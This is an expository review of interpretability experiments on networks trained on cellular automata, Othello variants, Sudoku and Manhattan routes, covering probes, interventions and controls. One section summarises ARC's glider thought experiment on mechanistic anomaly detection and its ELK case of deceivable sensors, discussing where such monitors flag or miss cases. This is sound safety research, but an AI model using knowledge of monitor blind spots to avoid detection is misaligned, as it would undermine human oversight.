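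Gray presents the result as refuting the claim that transformers can only interpolate between labelled examples, and it does refute the strongest form of that claim. A network that relied only on similarity to labelled patterns would have failed on Rule 150, whatever happened at later steps. However, the training signal determined the answer, so the result does not show a transformer going beyond the evidence in that signal.

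A second experiment, without cellular automata, has the same feature. A transformer receives five whole numbers and must reconstruct a calculation made of two operations, each chosen from seven, such as XOR, AND and a shift of the binary digits. Gray kept one of the 49 ordered pairs of operations out of training, though each operation still appeared in other pairs. Averaged over all choices of the missing pair, the transformer's accuracy on it was 41.8 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for a kernel method and 0 for nearest neighbours. For seven of the missing pairs, Gray also tried a program that built a table for each operation from the training calculations and searched their combinations. It scored at least 99.2 per cent on every one, so the training data contained nearly everything needed.

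This experiment includes a better-controlled ablation. Removing one attention head lowered accuracy on a missing pair from 69 to 47 per cent, but lowered accuracy on the pairs used in training by only 1.7 percentage points. Comparing accuracy on 111 and the seven visible patterns in the same way for Rule 150 would show whether any part of the network matters especially for the recovered entry.

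## Gliders: whether a model of cells also represents objects

Unlike the neighbour count, the rule's identity and Gray's hidden table entry, gliders are not part of the rule. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels across the grid, and people watching Life see it as one moving object. Life's rule uses only the states of a cell and its neighbours, so a network could apply it perfectly without any internal variable for gliders.

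### Four steps of a glider

Early Life players noticed the glider in the 1970s while following how small patterns develop, according to LifeWiki's *Tutorials/General technology*. The table shows the same 4 by 4 patch of an otherwise empty grid at five moments, with live cells as black dots:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | · ● · · | · · · · | · · · · | · · · · | · · · · |
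| row 2 | · · ● · | ● · ● · | · · ● · | · ● · · | · · ● · |
| row 3 | ● ● ● · | · ● ● · | ● · ● · | · · ● ● | · · · ● |
| row 4 | · · · · | · ● · · | · ● ● · | · ● ● · | · ● ● ● |

In the first step, the top cell and the leftmost cell have one live neighbour each, so they die. The other three have two or three and survive. Two dead cells with exactly three live neighbours come alive, which brings the total back to five. Each later step also has two deaths and two births. After two steps the shape is a mirror image of the original, and after four it has its original shape again, one cell further down and one further right. The cycle then repeats until the glider meets something.

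By step 4, all five of the original live cells have died, although one has come alive again, so the glider is not a fixed set of cells. A variable for it would have to record its position, direction of travel and *phase*, meaning which of the four arrangements it is in. Biehl's *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* lists describing a system that moves through another system as an open problem for mathematics.

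Such a variable would make some predictions much easier. To find a lone glider 100 steps later, a program could add 25 to its row and 25 to its column instead of using the rule to update the grid 100 times. But applying the rule also always gives the right answer. As *Emergence Explained* puts it, a run of Life proceeds the same way whether or not anyone notices the gliders.

The logic-gate circuit in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* shows that a trained network can move gliders correctly without representing them as objects. The circuit passes only each cell's new state to the next step, so it has nowhere to store a record of a travelling object.

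### Finding an object through a correlation

Paul Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) uses gliders to illustrate a proposal by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical AI safety research. The post is a thought experiment with illustrative numbers, and nobody trained a network for it.

Some scientists observe a game of Life through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At each step, a sensor fires if its cell is live. The scientists know nothing else about Life. Each sensor fires on 0.1 per cent of steps, so if the two were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps. This happens on 0.01 per cent of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that an object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider without knowing what it consists of.

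They then train a model that turns random bits into realistic readings for both sensors. Christiano supposes that this model works by filling a large grid with 10 per cent live cells, running Life for 1,000 steps and outputting the states of the two sensor cells. The task is to find gliders inside the model.

ARC proposes looking for the reason the model produces the correlation. This reason is written as a *heuristic argument*, which proceeds like a proof but makes estimates that later information can revise. According to ARC's *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, the default assumption is that two quantities X and Y are unrelated unless something specific connects them, so E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E is the average.

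The simplest argument treats all cells as independent at every step. Starting with 10 per cent of cells live, it predicts 5 per cent after one step, about 0.75 per cent after two and almost none soon after. The estimate for the first step is right, but the later ones are too low because neighbouring cells are no longer independent and real games leave stable debris. More importantly, this argument predicts no relation between A and B.

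A better argument adds a particular chain of events:

1. The random starting grid contains a glider at a given place with a probability of about 0.004 per cent.
2. The cells in its path are probably empty.
3. If the glider is on the right diagonal, the rule carries it through A and, 100 steps later, through B.

This predicts the A–B pattern on about 0.004 per cent of steps, which is 40 times the rate for independent sensors but less than half the actual rate. The estimate is deliberately crude. Its first figure is four phases times the chance that five given cells are all live (4 × 0.1⁵), which ignores both the dead cells that a glider also needs and the gliders that form later in the game.

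The scientists can now use the argument to detect when a new A–B pattern from the model is due to a glider. It is if a glider appeared in the model's grid and its path was clear, so they check both. This is easy here, but ARC notes that such a check may be impossible for heuristic arguments in general.

### What the scientists have to know

In a comment, Ramana Kumar pointed out that readers can calculate the share of live cells after one step but the scientists cannot, because they don't know how Life works. Christiano replied that they do know how their *model* works, since they can inspect every operation it performs. They don't have to follow the argument or understand what the operations stand for, as long as their method searches the model's internals.

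Kumar also asked how the scientists could notice, as the post suggests, that A–B patterns are more common when few live cells are nearby. Christiano called this confusing shorthand. The scientists would notice only that the correlation is stronger when the sensors are quiet. With more sensors, they could also work out which ones are close together and how active each region is, but they could not connect any of this directly to live cells.

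These replies still assume that the model simulates the grid, but a model could produce the same statistics without doing so. It could fire A at random on 0.1 per cent of steps, fire B 100 steps later in a tenth of those cases, and add enough random firings of B to reach the right total. A single instruction would then produce the correlation, and no search of the model would find five cells or a path. Matching the sensor readings therefore does not guarantee that the model contains a glider.

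Even the model that Christiano describes has no separate variable for gliders. It computes cell states, and gliders appear only in the argument about why the model's outputs are correlated. If the proposal works, it would therefore locate gliders in a model that never uses them as objects.

### Which cases count as gliders

A full explanation of the correlation would include rarer causes, such as Christiano's example of the acorn, a small pattern that grows for a long time and might occasionally set off both sensors at the right interval. A detector based on the full explanation would misclassify acorns as gliders. ARC therefore proposes to consider every argument that explains at least, say, 99.9 per cent of the correlation in the training data, and to flag a new case if any of these arguments fails to cover it. If acorns account for only 0.01 per cent of the correlation, an argument that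 leaves them out still passes the threshold, so the detector flags every acorn.

This test also rejects some real gliders. The argument above assumes that gliders form by chance in the starting grid, so it does not cover one that comes from a *glider gun*, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two firings. An argument would have to explain both the correlation in training and why A and B each fired in the new case. For a glider from a gun, the explanation of B's firing should include a glider passing through A with a clear path ahead, which is enough to also explain the A–B pattern. ARC admits that it is unclear what a correlation in a single case means, and says of this approach that it is "just not sure if it will work".

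If it did, ARC would expect these verdicts:

| What happens | Due to a glider? |
|---|---|
| one glider passes through A and a different one through B | no |
| the glider hits debris, and a new glider forms nearby and continues to B | no |
| the glider starts to break up on debris, and a second collision restores it | probably not |
| a gun produced the glider | hopefully yes |
| machinery clears the debris out of the glider's path | hopefully yes |

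In the second and third cases, the right five cells may arrive at B exactly on time and still not count, because the correlation must also have its usual cause. Christiano accepts that, similarly, an atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, because its properties occur together for an unusual reason.

The detector could also flag every new case, because each one has some irrelevant feature that was rare in training, such as a certain combination of live cells far from both sensors. An argument restricted to grids without that feature still explains nearly all of the correlation, but it does not cover the new case. ARC hoped to exclude such arguments, for example by fixing one argument in advance and considering only parts of it, but had not shown that this works.

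ARC is interested in sensors that can be deceived. In its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a model predicts that a diamond will appear to remain in a vault, and the problem is to tell whether the model predicts this for the normal reason.

### Testing whether a network uses gliders

If a probe can read a glider's position from the activations of a network trained on Life, that is weak evidence that the network uses gliders in its computation, because simple linear filters can find gliders in the input. A filter with weight 1 on the five live cells of a glider pattern and −1 on the dead cells in and bordering its 3 by 3 block outputs 5 for that pattern and less for any other. A glider has four phases and can travel in four directions, so 16 such filters find every isolated glider on the raw board.

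A network that predicts one step ahead gains nothing from representing gliders, since the 3 by 3 block around each cell already determines that cell's next state. A network trained on many boards with gliders to predict 20 steps ahead in a single pass would be more likely to represent them. In 20 steps a glider moves five cells diagonally, and the network could learn that shift as a shortcut.

To test this, researchers could give the network a board with one glider and change the activations at a middle layer so that the probe places the glider three columns further right. If later layers use the glider's position, the predicted board should contain an intact glider three columns to the right of its correct position. If later layers work from the cells instead, the glider should appear in its correct position or break up.

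The change must not move the cells as well. The directions in which the probe finds the glider may overlap with those that carry the states of single cells, and in that case a network with no glider variable would also output a shifted glider. Researchers would therefore need probes for the individual cells at the same layer, and would have to restrict the change to directions that leave those readings alone. The two descriptions then disagree, and the prediction shows which one the network follows. (Linear probes can miss some of the cell information, so the reverse test is worth running too, with the cells changed and the glider's position left alone.)

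A random change of the same size would serve as a control, like the random masking in *Spatial Induction Heads*. The control is especially informative here because a random change is very unlikely to produce five correctly arranged cells in a new place. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since the probe might have found the wrong directions.

A simpler test uses only the network's outputs. If the top cell of the glider in the table is missing at the start, the other four cells turn into a stationary ring of six after three steps. A network that recognises gliders loosely might predict a moving glider anyway. Placing debris in the glider's path would be another test of this kind. A network that passes these tests could still have a glider variable, if that variable is precise and accounts for obstacles.

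### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have changed a glider variable inside a network trained on Life. The closest work is *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a network that has to predict through a coarser description of the board. The network condenses each 3 by 3 window into one unit and two successive boards into one coarse state, predicts the next coarse state, and expands that into the next two boards.

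Yang and colleagues trained the network on steps 100 to 120 of games with random starting boards. It reproduced stationary and oscillating patterns but blurred gliders. They attribute the blurring to the small number of gliders in the training data. When they added training boards that started with two gliders, the network predicted boards with three gliders more clearly.

The blur suggests that the network had not learned Life's rule. A glider moves by the same births, survivals and deaths as every other pattern, so a network that had learned the complete rule would predict gliders correctly without having seen one. The improvement after further training could mean that the network learned something specific to gliders, or that it became better at predicting the cell patterns gliders contain. The coarse description covers every window, whether or not the window contains a glider, and the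 experiments on Life do not test whether altering that description moves a predicted glider.

Studies of Life itself show that describing it in terms of objects can be useful, whether or not networks learn to do so. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) compared ways of grouping cells into larger units, some of which followed the paths of gliders. As the units moved further apart, the number of distinct outputs the measure assigned to them fell to five, including the glider's four phases.

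*Reconciling emergences* (2020) set pairs of small patterns on collision courses on a 15 by 15 grid and ran Life for 1,000 steps. The researchers recorded only which types of pattern were present, not their positions or orientations. This record predicted its own later value better than the cells did when each cell was counted separately. The difference was 0.58 on the study's measure, where any value above zero counts as emergence. The record still cannot contain any information about the future that the whole grid lacks, because the grid determines every later state.

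Networks sometimes represent units larger than a cell. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) trained probes on a transformer that works on a Sudoku-style grid. The 81 probes for single cells never became fully accurate, while 243 probes for larger structures had almost no error from the fourth layer onwards. That number fits one probe for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. But a network that learns the rules of Sudoku has a direct use for these structures because the rules refer to them, whereas Life's rule refers to nothing larger than a 3 by 3 block.

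## Othello and its variants: the same question with a hidden board

A network can predict Life perfectly without representing gliders, but a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello can hardly do so without representing the board. Its input is only a list of moves, so researchers can find the board in its activations only if the network has reconstructed it.

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so knowing who played on a square is not enough to tell who owns it twenty moves later.

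### The original experiment

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it neither the rules nor the layout of the board, so the 60 playable squares were just arbitrary tokens. The model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. They trained another model on data that excluded all games starting with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, which memorised games cannot explain.

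They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error at any layer:

| | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from information about the moves in the network's activations. The untrained network serves as a control because its activations also carry some of this information. On that network, the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one.

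To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe decoded a different state for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the change. On boards that legal play can never produce, they averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change.

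The linear probe failed because its labels were "black" and "white". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the same model encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let s be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m × s = 1. Like parity, this product is not a weighted sum of m and s, so a linear probe cannot compute it from them.

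A linear probe for black, white and empty squares can still recognise the empty ones, even if it has to guess the colours of the rest. About 53 per cent of squares are empty, so this would make it right about 76 per cent of the time (53 + 47/2). Nanda and colleagues' probe reached 75 per cent with these labels and 99.6 per cent with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". Their untrained control, at about 35 per cent, is too weak to be useful, because always answering "empty" does better. Guessing the most common state of each square at each move is a stronger baseline, with an accuracy of 61.8 per cent.

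Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per board, about as few as the more complicated method.

These results go beyond what a probe for neighbour counts can show in a Life network. Whether a square is empty is a linear function of the moves, but which player owns it is not, so a simple function could not compute ownership directly from the input.

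The results also depend on the training games. Li and colleagues trained a second model on championship games, which are fewer and played strategically. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, and even the nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a model trained on championship games does not treat the same board as the same state. It predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same position.

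### A board assembled from partial rules

Othello-GPT cannot update the board after every move, as a person following a transcript would. Each update would need the finished board from the previous move, and Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take as many layers as there are moves. The model has eight layers, and a game can last up to 60 moves.

One proposal is that the model adds up many local rules, each tied to particular squares and only usually right. The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one of them. If a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The four squares form a line in from the edge, so a move to A4 has often just captured the discs next to it. But the move may have captured discs only along another line, and other rules then have to outweigh this one.

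This reading is consistent with the linear board finding, because the probes show that the model represents the board, while the heuristics concern how it computes the board. The successful edits on unreachable boards are also consistent with heuristics, because an edit supplies the finished board and bypasses the heuristics that would have produced it.

The model may also work out legal moves from the board in a piecemeal way. From about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty and most of them are legal. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in these endgames, so it apparently combines several methods.

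In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules systematically. For each MLP neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from at most four successive yes-or-no conditions on the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

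They then tested whether the neurons do what the trees describe. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that each make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons for one pattern. The move's probability fell by 5.7 percentage points on boards with that pattern and by 3.1 points on boards with the other pattern. The probability dropped below a hundredth of its original value in 5.8 per cent of cases, compared with 1.5 per cent for the control. The neurons therefore have a specific effect, but the move usually remained among the top predictions, so the trees capture only part of the mechanism.

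A single neuron may take part in several rules at once. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) tried to separate these rules in a transformer trained on 6 by 6 Othello. Zhang replaced each MLP with a much wider layer trained to do the same job with only a few features active at a time. Decision trees described 58.1 per cent of these features almost perfectly in the first layer, but only 1.8 per cent in the sixth. Simple descriptions are expected in the first layer, because its features are computed from little more than the moves. Later layers may still follow rules that the trees missed, because a tree can succeed only if the researcher has supplied the right concepts, and Zhang found that these were missing for 13 to 20 per cent of features.

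Other evidence points towards more structure than a loose collection of rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* proposes that attention copies each disc's colour from earlier moves, and reports mild evidence against the heuristics account of individual neurons. However, its theory of how the MLPs compute flips failed. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the board directions can be built from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that combines the two. The model's representation of the board can thus be systematic even if the model computes it with local rules.

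The board finding also holds beyond one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. Zhang cites the study as support for heuristics, but Yuan and Søgaard present it as stronger evidence for a world model.

A model that relies on imperfect rules should make occasional mistakes, and Cao and colleagues found that Othello-GPT makes more of them than its 0.01 per cent error rate suggests. That rate covers only the model's top prediction. The total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. This fits the view that the model relies on heuristics but does not prove it, since any inexact method could produce such errors.

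### Two games in one network

Life and HighLife share most of their table, and a network trained on both could either keep two copies or share what they have in common. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, studied the equivalent choice for ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and three variants:

| | Legal moves | Flanked discs | Move tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | must flank a disc | all change colour | standard |
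| NoMidFlip | must flank a disc | only the outermost two in a line change colour | standard |
| DelFlank | must touch one of the player's own discs | disappear | standard |
| Iago | must flank a disc | all change colour | scrambled |

DelFlank also starts from a different arrangement of discs. NoMidFlip is the closest counterpart to HighLife, because it differs from Classic only when a move flanks three or more discs in one line.

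Chawla and colleagues trained transformers of Othello-GPT's size on 20 million games of one kind, or on 40 million split equally between two kinds. No token identifies the game. Their score is 1 if a model's predicted probabilities are ideal and 0 if they are no better than a uniform guess over all moves. Every model scored above 0.98. On Classic games, the model trained on Classic alone scored 0.995 and the one trained on both Classic and NoMidFlip scored 0.991.

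Many opening sequences are legal in both games of a pair but lead to different boards. The ideal prediction then weights each game by the probability that it is the one being played. If Classic allowed eight moves at some turn and NoMidFlip allowed ten, the move played had a probability of 1/8 under Classic and 1/10 under NoMidFlip. Even though the move is legal in both games, it multiplies the odds in favor of Classic by 5/4.

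### What the games share

Chawla and colleagues trained separate board probes for the two games in each mixed model and compared the probes' directions. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical. Because Iago scrambles the tokens, they also looked for a rotation of the activation space that would bring the two sets of directions together:

| Classic compared with | Similarity | After rotation |
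|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | about 0.95 | up to about 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |

Rotation alone raises the similarity of random directions to 0.68, because a 512-dimensional space leaves a lot of freedom to align 192 directions. The scores for the games are well above 0.68.

A better test of Iago used whole activations instead of probes. Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation for all layers, then ran the model on new Classic games and rotated its activations at one layer. The model then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, except when the rotation was applied at the last layer. It evidently uses the same computation for both sets of tokens.

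They also edited the board of one game with the probe directions of the other, which worked nearly as well as using the matching probe. This is unsurprising for NoMidFlip, because the two games' probe directions are almost the same. The DelFlank result is more informative, though they applied the edit at all eight layers at once, which could hide differences between layers.

### Where the games part

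In the Classic–NoMidFlip model, the two games' representations differed most for the squares most likely to have different owners under the two sets of rules. By the last layer, this probability accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across squares in how similar the two representations were.

Chawla and colleagues next trained a probe to read the probability of each game. In the first four layers, the probe did no better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw list of moves. From the fifth layer on, its estimates were about 90 per cent accurate. They traced the change to a path that starts in the fourth layer's MLP and runs through one attention head and the MLP in the fifth layer. The fourth layer's MLP writes a signal mainly on squares where the two games differ.

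They tested this path on sequences that were still legal in both games, looking only at moves legal in exactly one of them. Without steering, the moves legal only in Classic received 0.48 of the probability on these moves. Steering the path towards Classic raised this share to 0.68, and steering it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Steering the next most important head in the fifth layer had no effect.

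Switching the path off raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115, about a hundredfold. It also lowered the total probability of legal moves from 0.999 to 0.964. If the two measurements cover the same sequences, at least two thirds of the lost probability went to moves that neither game allows, so the path does more than determine which game's rules the model applies.

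The Classic–DelFlank model handled ambiguity differently. Chawla and colleagues estimate that of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Classic at move 10. On longer sequences that both games allow, the probe for the Classic board was about 99 per cent accurate and the probe for the DelFlank board only 67 per cent. Steering in the fifth layer had almost no effect. Steering in the second layer made DelFlank moves more likely and raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77 per cent. The model apparently began treating these sequences as Classic early, because almost none of its training games stayed ambiguous for long.

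Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, and every mixed model was trained on an equal mix of two games. Their results show that the two games share a board representation within the model, but not that such a model could play a third game.

### Sudoku: rows and boxes instead of cells

The Sudoku transformer in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* learned from solutions written as tokens that each name a cell and its digit. As the glider section described, its activations show which digits each row, column and box contains more clearly than what each cell contains. Probes alone are weak evidence here, because a simple sum over nine possible input tokens can determine whether row 1 contains a 5.

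The interventions provide stronger evidence. Kniazev and Fijalkow, who trained the model, changed its activations to indicate that a digit was already present in the row, column and box of the cell it was about to fill. In most layers, this changed the top prediction in about 99 per cent of cases. They also found 91 neurons in the last layer that respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Switching off the neurons for one such cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59, while the score for another such cell on the same grid hardly changed. They used only one model and one method of editing the row, column and box directions.

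Othello's rules concern a player's own discs and the opponent's, and Sudoku's rules concern rows, columns and boxes. Networks trained on these games represent the board in those terms rather than in the most obvious ones. The equivalent for a Life network is a cell's situation, meaning its current state and its number of live neighbours.

### What a matching study of Life would measure

A transformer could train on equal numbers of Life and HighLife histories without being told which rule applies. If both rules start from the same random boards, a history gives no evidence of its rule until it includes the outcome for a dead cell with six live neighbours. Until then, the ideal probability that such a cell comes alive is exactly one half.

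Researchers would have to control how often this ambiguity occurs, since the two MetaOthello pairs suggest that it affects where the network selects between the rules. Half-full random boards of 16 by 16 cells almost always contain a dead cell with six live neighbours, but with 20 per cent of cells live, about four boards in five have none. A network trained only on half-full boards would rarely need to represent both rules as possible, much like the Classic–DelFlank model.

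Probes at each layer should then predict each cell's state, its number of live neighbours, and the probability of each rule. The same probes trained on the raw frames would serve as a baseline. The activations for Life and HighLife should also be compared separately for each of the 18 combinations of cell state and neighbour count. If the network handles everything the two rules have in common in the same way, the activations should differ mainly for dead cells with six live neighbours.

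Steering would be a more precise test here than in Othello, where flipping one disc can change which moves are legal across the board. Moving the activations from Life towards HighLife should make the model predict that every dead cell with six live neighbours comes alive, and leave its other predictions for the next board unchanged. A random change of the same size would again be the control, and the study should score the dead cells with six live neighbours separately.

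Iago also has a simple counterpart in Life. Swapping the tokens for live and dead cells turns Life into the rule B0123478/S01234678. A network trained on both versions could use the same computation for both, and fitting a rotation on some boards and testing it on others would show whether it does.

Researchers would again need many training rules and some held-out ones to test whether a network treats the rule as a variable. They could use the training rules to find the direction for a single table entry, then steer along it under a rule the network has never seen. If the network treats that entry as a variable, steering should change only the cells the entry applies to.

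## What a result in a cellular automaton shows about other networks

A probe can find the neighbour count inside a network trained on Life even if the network doesn't count neighbours. Even if it does count them, a language model trained on text may work quite differently. Researchers can check whether the Life network counts neighbours by analysing it, since it is small. It is harder to check whether a language model works the same way, because nobody has fully analysed one and nobody can write down the rule behind its training data.

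### A count that comes free with the copies

If a layer only copies the states of a cell's eight neighbours into eight slots, with 1 for live and 0 for dead, a linear probe with a weight of 1 on each slot outputs the exact neighbour count, but the probe does the adding. The same can happen when the layer mixes the states together. Nine or more filters with random weights and no activation function almost certainly preserve the states of all nine cells in the 3×3 block, so some weighted sum of their outputs also equals the count.

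Probes for quantities that no weighted sum can match exactly are more informative, but they can still score well when the layer has not computed the quantity. For example, a single weighted sum with a threshold can predict that a cell will be live if at most three of its neighbours are live, and dead otherwise. This prediction is wrong for only 46 of the 512 neighbourhood patterns, so it matches Life's next state with 91 per cent accuracy on half-full random boards. A probe accuracy of 93 per cent at some layer is therefore little evidence that the layer has begun to apply Life's rule.

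Suppose that two networks both start from the eight copied slots. The first adds them up and checks the total. The second compares them with Gilpin's templates, one for each exact pattern that leads to a live cell, and never adds up the neighbours. The probe reads the count perfectly in both. An intervention can tell them apart: add 1/8 to every slot, which raises the probe's reading by one. In a network that uses the count, exactly four situations should then change their outcome:

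| Cell | Live neighbours | Normal outcome | Outcome if the count is one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| dead | 2 | dead | live |
| dead | 3 | live | dead |
| live | 1 | dead | live |
| live | 3 | live | dead |

In the template network, none of the four outcomes changes. For the two patterns that lead to a live cell, the matching template's output falls only from 1 to 0.75, and for the other two, every template still outputs 0. This test is useful because the count hypothesis predicts which outcomes will change.

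### Controls for a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limitations of probing. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), researchers now agree that a probe's accuracy can be interpreted only relative to a stated control. A failed probe is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the quantity isn't linearly readable at that point in the network.

One control is to train the same probe on an untrained network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) did this for a network that generates molecules. The probe for how drug-like a molecule is scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. Only the trained network generated good molecules, so it had learned something, but these probes couldn't detect it. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) applies the same control to a language model.

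For a transformer trained on Life, a probe on an untrained network is too weak a control. An untrained attention layer spreads its weight almost evenly over the board, so a probe on it would read the neighbour count poorly. A probe on a trained layer would do better even if the layer had learned only to copy the neighbours. Researchers therefore also need a baseline probe trained on the nine raw cells. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests a finer control that keeps one property of the trained weights and randomises the rest. In a Life transformer, researchers could keep the trained attention and randomise everything after it.

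A probe can also memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang propose training the same probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. For Life, each of the 512 patterns would get a random label. If a network has one unit for each pattern, a linear probe can fit any such labelling perfectly. Testing on new boards won't reveal this memorising because they contain the same patterns, so researchers have to hold out patterns as well. With several rules, they have to hold out rules from the probe's training, as Kazemian and colleagues did.

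### Many explanations for one small network

Even a successful intervention can fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every part that connects the inputs to the output, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

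They then assigned logic gates to the units of each circuit and found an average of 535.8 assignments that fitted the activations. For example, suppose a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if any value above 0.25 counts as "on", and AND if only values above 0.75 do. Both readings fit the activations, but they imply different roles for later units.

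Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not produce a single explanation either. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues took two such formulas and looked for units that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested these units by replacing their activations with ones from another input and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

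The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two to five units, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several gates at once lowered the median, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from noise), so fitting them rules out very little, whereas an explanation of a Life network has to fit 512 patterns. The threshold problem can't arise in the logic-gate circuit for Life, because each gate outputs exactly 0 or 1. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the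 network's behaviour. Researchers can still rule out particular explanations, as they would rule out counting in the template network by using the test with 1/8 in each slot. But a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour may not be the one the network uses.

### What the grid makes easier

Automata are convenient for reasons that also make them unlike most other data. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) calls one-dimensional automata a "minimal, fully observable sandbox". Each convenience removes a difficulty that a language model or video model has to deal with, and some of the other experiments restore one of them:

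| Feature of the automaton | Difficulty it removes | Experiment that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| the rule is exact and known | deciding whether a prediction is wrong | none so far |
| the rule is local | finding out which inputs matter | Othello, where a move can flip distant discs |
| the rule is deterministic | weighing precedents that disagree | random rules in *Spatial Induction Heads* |
| the whole state is visible | remembering or reconstructing what is hidden | Othello, where the network sees only moves |
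| the data show every case many times | handling cases that are rare or missing | Gray's hidden table entry |

Adding a difficulty that Life lacks often changed the result. For example, Gray's networks recovered a hidden entry only when they trained on several steps in a particular way. A finding that holds after several of these changes is a better candidate for transfer to other networks than one from Life alone. But the experiments mostly add one difficulty at a time, and text has all five at once.

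Researchers also know in advance what to look for in a network trained on an automaton, such as a neighbour count or a rule table. With a network trained on text, they first have to guess which quantities it might represent.

### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the street map of Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Like Life, it is an exact world, but it is less regular. Their transformers never saw the map. They read a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, and had to predict the next direction.

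Checking only whether the next move is legal is a weak test. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time because the columns are hardly ever full.

Vafa and colleagues therefore added two tests. *Compression* asks whether two routes to the same place, with the same destination, allow the same continuations in the network. *Distinction* asks whether the network can tell two different situations apart by the continuations they allow. Precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true ones that it finds. All figures are percentages:

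| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shortest routes | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| shortest routes with varied traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

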